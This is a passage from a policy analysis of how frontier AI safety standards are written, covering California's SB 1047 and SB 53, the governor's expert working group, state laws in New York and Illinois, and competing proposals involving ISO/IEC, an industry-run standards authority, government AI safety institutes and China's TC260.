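Companies have much less standing to decide how much risk other people should bear. A developer may know how to measure a model's contribution to an attack, but that gives it no special authority to decide that the result is acceptable. The Berkeley researchers had an advantage here because they could recommend limits and decisions to stop without needing a developer's vote. However, no developer had to respond. A weaker clause from a committee may reduce risk more than a better one in an academic document if companies follow the committee's.

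NIST describes itself as a neutral convener, with some support from businesses and from its published record of comments. It can also request information on behalf of the public with more authority than a trade body or a university. But government priorities change faster than standards do. Within about three years, the consortium has gone from AI safety to AI innovation and adoption, and it now seeks experts in "super intelligence metrology" on its application page. An outside expert who joined in 2023 to work on severe risks might reasonably wonder whether its name and focus will change again.

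The INCITS framework could draw on all three sources, because NIST has a seat and the Berkeley centre was due to take part in the summer discussion. The Berkeley researchers would do well to submit the profile's provisions on risk limits and decisions to stop as proposed text before the group settles on a first draft. Companies could still reject the provisions, but would have to explain why to the other members.

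## Expert advice in California's frontier AI laws

Voluntary standards matter more to companies once a law refers to them, as California's SB 53 has done for the largest frontier developers since January 2026. SB 53 was the state's second attempt at a frontier AI law, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A safety nonprofit helped draft SB 1047 and campaigned for it, while academics chosen by the governor wrote the report that legislators used for SB 53.

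### A nonprofit as sponsor

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or develop it with the legislator who introduces it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three for SB 1047: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies severe risks from AI. Gorrell (2024) reported in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* that the fund helped draft the bill. The fund's senior policy counsel said the centre had set it up partly because Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, got in touch.

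The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the sponsors, also credits the three groups with much of the bill's detail. Legislative records name a bill's sponsors but usually don't show who drafted which clause, so the fund's contribution is hard to separate from Wiener's.

The final version of SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm before training began. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required it to hire an outside auditor. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the penalty could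 have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it for a first offence ($20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing) and 30% for repeat offences.

The audit requirement led to the conflict-of-interest charge. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Gray Swan launched publicly in June 2024, four months after Wiener introduced the bill. The next day, Gorrell argued that its products seemed well suited to supplying the data the bill's audits would need.

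Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company, would not become one, and did not depend on the bill. Hendrycks nevertheless gave up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

Hendrycks's divestment was a better answer to the concern about a conflict of interest than his denial, because a company can profit from an audit rule by selling test software without auditing anyone. Astral Codex Ten put the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Quach (2024) reported in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* that he was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. Musk supported the bill, but this link is weaker evidence of a conflict, since xAI trains large models and would probably have had to comply.

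The European AI Office asked candidates for chair of its Code of Practice to declare their interests before it chose among them. Nobody appoints a bill's sponsor, so in California it was left to a journalist to examine the sponsor's interests, which happened after the bill had passed the state Senate.

### The arguments and the veto

Scientists disagreed about SB 1047. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Wiener argued that governments had too often waited for technology to do harm before acting. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis called basic risk assessments the "bare minimum" to expect of the industry and noted that the bill would prohibit the use of a model only in extreme cases. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also listed Anthropic among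 the supporters.

Opponents mainly argued that the bill would stifle innovation. Fortune (2024) named the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the investor Marc Andreessen among them. OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi raised similar concerns, and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would put California's position as a centre of AI innovation at tremendous risk.

In August 2024, Wiener followed industry's advice and dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for a European legal newsletter. The amended bill replaced the division with a nine-member board that would have issued guidance and set standards for auditors. It then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

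The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though this also covered dozens of other policies. Days before the veto, Newsom said that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was", which suggests that he found neither side's experts decisive.

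In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe but objected to regulating models by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for not being based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

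The first objection supports extending a law to small models at least as much as it supports vetoing one for large models. The second applies better to a hiring program, whose danger depends on its use, than to a frontier model. A model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability even if most customers use it to summarise emails. Outside experts could try to answer the complaint about evidence.

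### The governor's working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Li of Stanford, who had criticized the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

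Li also had a commercial interest in AI as chief executive of World Labs, which works on models of three-dimensional space. The report lists her affiliation as Stanford. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, was an early backer of World Labs, according to the podcast page for *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025). He was also a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047, Fortune (2024) reported. Li led the group with two other people, and nothing shows that her connection to Casado affected its advice. But critics had reason to ask about the connection too if they thought Hendrycks should not help to write a bill while owning part of Gray Swan.

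The leaders described the work as independent scholarship that did not represent their institutions. Neither the first progress note, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), nor the final report's account of its origins identifies who paid for the work. The writers all worked for universities or Carnegie, so their ordinary salaries may have covered much of their time.

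In December 2024, three months before the draft, people involved were already suggesting that the group might recommend something less intrusive than SB 1047, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom’s California AI Safety Experts Eye Less Intrusive Policy* (2024).

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. Wiener and a trade association for computer and communications companies praised the draft. The news site CalMatters also quoted Jonathan Mehta Stein, who runs a group that campaigns on technology and democracy, complaining that the draft mostly urged the state to wait and see. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025), some safety groups welcomed the draft's support for outside audits, while others wanted tougher rules.

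The group received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, a better balance than on most standards committees. It promised not to publish or attribute individual responses, so outsiders cannot link most requests to changes in the report. A few organisations published their own comments, including the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025). Staff of the Institute for Law & AI also published theirs, *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), which dealt partly with liability and insurance.

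Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) summarise the comments and list their changes in the final version (17 June) of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, although some respondents had defended them. They also added material on whistleblowers who are not employees, and advised starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones.

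The 24 outside reviewers of the draft included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who were then helping to lead the EU Code, and Jessica Newman, a co-author of the Berkeley risk profile. Anka Reuel, another of the Code's vice-chairs, was on the California writing team. The same small group of specialists was therefore advising in both California and the EU.

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, but the report mainly reviews existing research and draws lessons from other industries. It cites tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer, to argue that AI developers should publish their risk assessments and let outsiders check them, an approach it calls "trust but verify". The report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", which left legislators to decide how much verification to require.

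### What SB 53 kept

Wiener had already introduced a new, narrower bill when the draft came out, and he used the report to develop the bill. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, but the Secure AI Project, founded in December 2024, replaced the Center for AI Safety's fund as a sponsor.

| Recommendation in the report | SB 53 as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and risk assessments | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Adopted |
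| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | Adopted, with a narrow definition |
| Have independent outsiders assess risks | Developers describe how they use third parties; no compulsory audit | Weakened |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law, and covering contractors | Covers such dangers if catastrophic, but only for employees who work on serious safety risks | Weakened |
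| Avoid thresholds based on company size or on computing power alone, and make them easy to update | Uses computing power and revenue; only the legislature can change them | Weakened |
| Protect outside researchers who test models from bans and lawsuits | No provision | Left out |
| Publish how people use models across the economy | No provision | Left out |

The report's advice to focus on marginal risk had a more useful result. SB 53 excludes dangerous information only if the public can find it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so developers cannot use a rival's model as the baseline.

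### How opposition changed the text

The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes legislators made to narrow the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the whistleblower protection that the July version had given contractors. Developers now send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally.

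Removing the audits weakened the bill's link to the working group's report more than any other change. The committee noted that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. Disclosure helps, but the state now depends heavily on employees to reveal when a company's published account is wrong. SB 53 does not protect outside testers who find that a company has misreported their results, or engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety.

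The amended definition of a serious incident also leaves gaps. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the theft counts as one only if someone dies or is injured. This caution did not come only from industry, since the working group had recommended a narrow start. But the group had also praised reporting systems in other fields that collect near misses, and the theft of a frontier model seems like a good example of a near miss.

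The record does not show which company or trade group asked for each change. In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for reducing the detail required in safety frameworks, so they probably influenced that change. They also criticized the revenue threshold, quoting the working group's warning that small companies can build dangerous models. These groups evidently did not get everything they wanted, and the higher threshold probably came more from concern for smaller developers than from their influence.

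Governor Newsom's influence is easier to see in SB 53's overall design than in particular clauses. The bill drops SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its mandatory shutdown mechanism and its state board. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of company size, even though Newsom had objected to regulating only the largest models. His later approval suggests that the threshold mattered less to him than the requirements for models above it.

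The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September 2025, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature, and Newsom signed it later that month. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president had co-led the working group, called it a historic law.

### What the law does with standards

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause names no standards body or document, and a developer could apparently satisfy it by explaining that it uses a different method. Brookings, a think tank, overstates the duty when it writes that frameworks must show alignment with standards.

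Even so, the clause gives people who write standards some influence over what companies disclose. If the INCITS project on frontier risk produces a standard that ties capability limits to the likelihood and severity of harm, a developer that still describes its limits only in words would struggle to explain its approach convincingly without mentioning the difference. If the developer writes that it follows the standard, that promise becomes enforceable, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about them. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter companies more than the fine does.

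The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also gives weight to documents that no one outside the industry has approved. The Frontier Model Forum's reports could qualify if enough developers follow them, while an academic profile could qualify only if industry agreed to it. A national or international standard at least needs approval from a committee that people from outside the industry can join.

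Standards can also affect the law's definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking federal and international standards into account. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law as hard to update. The group wants any federal version to let agencies start formal standard setting and enforce the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can accurately disclose a weak practice and still comply.

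### New York and Illinois

The California experts seem to be only indirectly connected to the New York and Illinois laws. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, legislators in those states were already considering bills with safety protocols and annual outside audits, so some ideas may have come to California from there. New York's RAISE Act later moved closer to SB 53. The version that legislators passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the law that takes effect in January 2027 caps them at $1 million and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone from the California group advised either state.

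Illinois's SB 315 went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will need criteria more specific than a developer's own promises. If a framework says the company tests for biological risks "where appropriate", an auditor can hardly ever find a breach. Standards could specify which tests to run, what evidence to keep, how much access auditors need, and what makes an auditor competent and independent. Commenters on the California draft had already warned that evaluation standards were lacking and that outsiders struggled to get access to models. SB 1047's board would have set auditing standards for California. The INCITS group, still recruiting members in June 2026, would have to work unusually fast to provide such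 standards for Illinois by 2028.

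## Proposals for who should write frontier AI standards

People have proposed three options for who should write the detailed criteria that Illinois's auditors will need: established standards bodies, a partnership between those bodies and faster specialist groups, or government AI safety institutes. The choice affects who outside experts would work for and how much they could learn about the models.

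### Established standards bodies

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents more than 45 million companies, recommends in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that governments refer to international standards in their laws and public contracts instead of writing their own technical requirements. The ICC is concerned about the burden of meeting separate requirements in each country. In a hypothetical case, a developer that releases a model in thirty countries could face thirty sets of tests. If each took a week and they were run one after another, testing would last more than half a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

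ISO and IEC already have most of what a worldwide standard would need. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers on SC 42, the two bodies' joint AI subcommittee. World trade rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions, and auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A new organisation would need years to build all this. ISO and IEC regularly review each standard and revise, confirm or withdraw it, whereas a research group may stop updating its guidance when a grant ends.

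The ICC concedes that standards work is often slower than AI development, and that some participants use the drafting to pursue their own policy or trade interests, but argues that standards can still be more responsive than regulation. The European record gives little support for this, since EN 18286 took slightly longer from request to citation than the AI Act took from proposal to publication.

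The ICC also wants regional standards to be identical to ISO and IEC ones wherever possible, and calls ISO/IEC 42001 the cornerstone of the field. Under that policy, the argument in JTC 21 would have gone the other way, and Europe would have had a standard whose definition of risk did not match its law. The ICC's other main examples cover risk management, impact assessment, data quality and information security, and none of them contains a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

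Under the ICC's proposal, outside experts would keep their current committee seats, which are mostly unpaid. The ICC wants volunteers from every sector, but its recommendation on money is that companies should get funding, tax incentives and training to take part. This support makes sense for a ten-person firm but very little sense for Microsoft. Governments that want balanced committees would do better to pay academics and charity staff, who have no commercial reason to attend.

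Committees have no good way to deal with industry's information advantage, because they know only what company engineers choose to tell them. Those engineers may also work for companies other than the ones building frontier models. People interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said that some established technology companies had great influence, while OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. A committee could therefore have the problems of industry influence without learning much about frontier models. This may change now that developers need standards for legal compliance.

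### Splitting the work by speed

Roberts and Ziosi want the established standards bodies to take on less. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards in those bodies, people in rival institutions such as business consortia, and people in government and companies who use the standards. They wanted this variety because standards writers know the procedures best but also want work for their own organisations. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Ziosi had worked on a faster alternative as a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice.

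The study uses fairness in large language models as its test case. A tester can check an older hiring program by comparing how often it accepts qualified people from different groups. No single comparison can establish that a language model is fair, because the same model might rank applicants, draft their references and describe disabled people in a story, and its developer might update it every few weeks. One existing specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers sources of bias and ways to measure it, but does not specifically address language models.

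Interviewees thought the established bodies had sound procedures, broad international membership, a record of useful standards and a strong reputation with governments and industry. They also described four weaknesses.

Few companies adopt international AI standards. The Frontier Model Forum, the safety institutes and MLCommons publish similar documents faster, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options. Certification might encourage companies to follow a standard, but a model's certificate could lose its value when the model is next updated.

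Committees are also badly equipped to settle questions of value, because members must present their disagreements as technical. Suppose hiring software invites 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women to interviews. The women's rate is 82% of the men's, so the software passes the American "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 80% as a possible sign of discrimination. One interviewee said that deploying a standard that followed this rule would be illegal in the United Kingdom.

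The third weakness is that civil society, small firms and poorer countries participate too little. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people very well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some interviewees said that large companies place people on several national committees to influence the international vote. This supports what Corporate Europe Observatory heard about JTC 21, although the interviewees are anonymous and some may have spoken to the Observatory too.

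An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Wider participation can lengthen the process, because new members sometimes reopen questions that the others had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. New organisations could replace the existing bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But companies had their own reasons to agree on internet standards, because computers that follow different ones cannot communicate. They have much less reason to agree on rules that mainly protect other people. The existing bodies could use fast-track procedures, but this would weaken the consensus their reputation depends on (as JTC 21's October 2025 shortcut might) and still be slower than a consortium.

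They prefer to split the work. The established bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and partner with newer groups that write specifications for "leading-edge" ones. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge, keep records and have an independent party check the results. A consortium or safety institute would specify the test itself and could replace it every few months.

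### From fairness to catastrophic risk

The study says its case is not meant to represent every area of AI, but its conclusion covers advanced AI in general. How well that conclusion applies to catastrophic risks depends on which of the four weaknesses also occur in that area.

Frontier AI standards clearly face the problem of speed, since a test of hacking skill can become too easy within months. Low adoption may be a bigger problem for standards on catastrophic risks. Employers can be sued for using biased software, so they have a reason to ask for a certificate. But few customers would pay more for a model because it is less likely to help someone start a pandemic, so a law would probably have to create demand for certification.

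Fairness standards need advice from the people whom biased systems harm, and an open committee is a reasonable place to get it. But the details of a biological weapons test should not go to 45 national delegations. Canada's safety institute recommends openness about methods in general but wants evaluators to withhold details like these, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The need to withhold them favours having small specialist groups write the tests.

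Disagreements over values are a bigger problem for the proposal. Governments disagree about what is fair, though almost none want a chatbot to help make a pathogen. Even so, they may disagree about how much extra risk to accept for a useful model. A limit on that risk has to change as research advances, so assigning standards only by how quickly they must change would leave the limit to specialists. Specialists have no more standing than developers to decide how much risk the public should bear, so it would be better for a public authority to set the limit.

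Waiting until practice is well established also suits fairness better than catastrophic risk. Biased hiring software produces complaints, lawsuits and data, so a committee that acts three years late can at least learn from them. A catastrophe might come with no such record, and nobody would want to wait for a catastrophe to get one. Roberts and Ziosi's proposal addresses this by having the partners work on new risks from the start, but it then depends heavily on those partners. The interviews give good reasons to keep detailed frontier tests out of slow committees, but much less evidence that the newer groups would write good ones.

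### An intermediary run by the developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which grew out of a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

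Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was soon reviewing a plan based on FINRA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by September the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. SAFA would therefore be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but no government agency would supervise it.

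金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists SAFA's planned tasks. SAFA would turn the companies' voluntary safety promises into specific standards, support outside testing before release, and write rules for reporting incidents. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors, so the companies that fund SAFA could influence who is allowed to audit them.

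The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere has an interest in saying this because it competes with them, but the objection is fair if smaller developers have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

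Roberts and Ziosi warn that overlapping institutions allow "forum shopping", in which companies choose the most convenient one. The three companies behind SAFA also founded the Frontier Model Forum, which supports the INCITS project. If outside experts persuade INCITS to adopt a strict clause, the companies could put their effort into SAFA instead. This would be harder under a law that refers to one specific document than under one that refers generally to industry best practice, as California's SB 53 does.

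Of the three proposals, an intermediary could offer outside experts the best working conditions. Hassabis wanted it to have enough money to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, and its staff would see models that a committee volunteer never does. This would greatly reduce the developers' information advantage, but the experts' salaries would come mostly from the companies they were judging. A fixed levy on developers, a board with an independent majority and a right to publish findings would make that dependence less of a problem. Roberts and Ziosi propose small continuing grants to help academics and people from poorer countries participate in the established bodies.

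### Government AI safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes can offer technical knowledge from experts who are not paid by AI companies. Kristina Fort's policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute because they employ technical specialists, work with one another across borders and can bring a country's AI experts together. Unlike ISO and IEC, they do not depend on selling standards, so they could publish theirs for free.

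Fort proposes three models, which could operate side by side:

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
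| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

In the first model, institutes from eleven like-minded signatories agree on standards for themselves and might later submit them to SC 42. In the second, the institutes negotiate with a Chinese counterpart. In the third, SC 42 keeps control and the institutes advise their national standards bodies, which might also nominate an institute's expert to a working group. Fort hopes this advice would protect these bodies from industry capture, because they often lack deep knowledge of AI.

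The ratings are Fort's judgements, and some are debatable. The second model scores higher on legitimacy than the first, even though Fort expects its talks to be closed and to mostly exclude industry, civil society and poorer countries. Interpretability is also an odd choice for the third model. The brief cites NIST's view that it needs more basic research, so the slowest and least expert forum would get one of the least mature topics. Terminology, which Fort also suggests for SC 42, is a much better fit.

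The first model has come closest to existing. The institutes formed a network in November 2024. Its ten current members are Kenya and nine of Fort's eleven signatories. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, have no separate membership. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that the network had finished its first best-practice guidance. It helps outside evaluators choose benchmarks, make their results comparable and find out what an AI model can do at its best.

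That guidance covers how to measure a capability, but the network has not set the safety thresholds that Fort had in mind. Fort wrote that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to set standards. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted that the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name suggests a narrower purpose, and the American institute has since stopped publishing its research.

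There are some signs of closer ties with the standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi thought these ties looked weak in June 2025, but three months earlier a conference in London had brought together leaders of ISO and IEC, staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the Frontier Model Forum and a Chinese state research academy, according to AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025). The Korean institute's speaker had more than ten years' experience in standards work, the kind of expertise Fort said the institutes needed.

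In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that the United States lead work on global standards through CAISI, similar institutes abroad and national industry bodies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. The standards would cover how to measure AI's role in developing its successors, when that work needs human review, and how to classify incidents. Governments would decide whether to write any of the standards into law. The plan calls for consulting independent experts, which would give them less control than the chairs of the EU's Code had.

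If institutes led the writing of standards, outside experts could join their staff, take contracts as SecureBio has, or comment on drafts. Taxpayers would pay the staff and contractors, so these experts would not rely on developers for money, but their work could end after an election. Institutes can also test models themselves instead of relying on a company's account. Most need the company's permission to do this, and the company might withdraw it if it dislikes the results. The EU's AI Office, which Fort counts as similar to an institute, is in a stronger position because the AI Act gives it the power to evaluate models.

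### China's cybersecurity standards committee

Fort's second and third models also require China's participation, but in 2024 China had no official AI safety institute. Fort named two research organisations as possible counterparts. Another candidate is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which reports to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator.

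TC260 has published three versions of an AI safety framework, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. The regulator guided work on the second version, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and that version's acknowledgements list technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories, universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework grades AI risks from low to "extremely serious", and TC260 invited experts to help turn this grading into a national standard, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

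The committee's secretariat is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and one of the institute's researchers chairs a TC260 study group, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the AI safety working group's meeting in May, where they discussed 16 proposed standards. The framework's acknowledgements contain more information about its contributors than the foreword of EN 18286 does about that standard's contributors. But they do not show who wrote which part, and an expert who disagreed with the regulator would probably have little chance of prevailing.

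International standards already influence Chinese ones without special negotiations. A Chinese standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risk draws on TC260's framework and on two international standards, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, according to SESEC's *SAC SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026). This is good evidence for working through ISO and IEC. However, the main risks the Chinese standard lists are problems such as discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes, and agreement on these may be easier than agreement on limits for frontier models.

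Fort's second model has begun to emerge in talks between the US and China. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. This is close to the incident plans Fort suggested, but economic officials held the talks, and they would still need specialists to define a reportable incident. TC260's risk levels would help only partly, because they depend on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A scale for incidents would also have to cover near misses and harm that has already happened.
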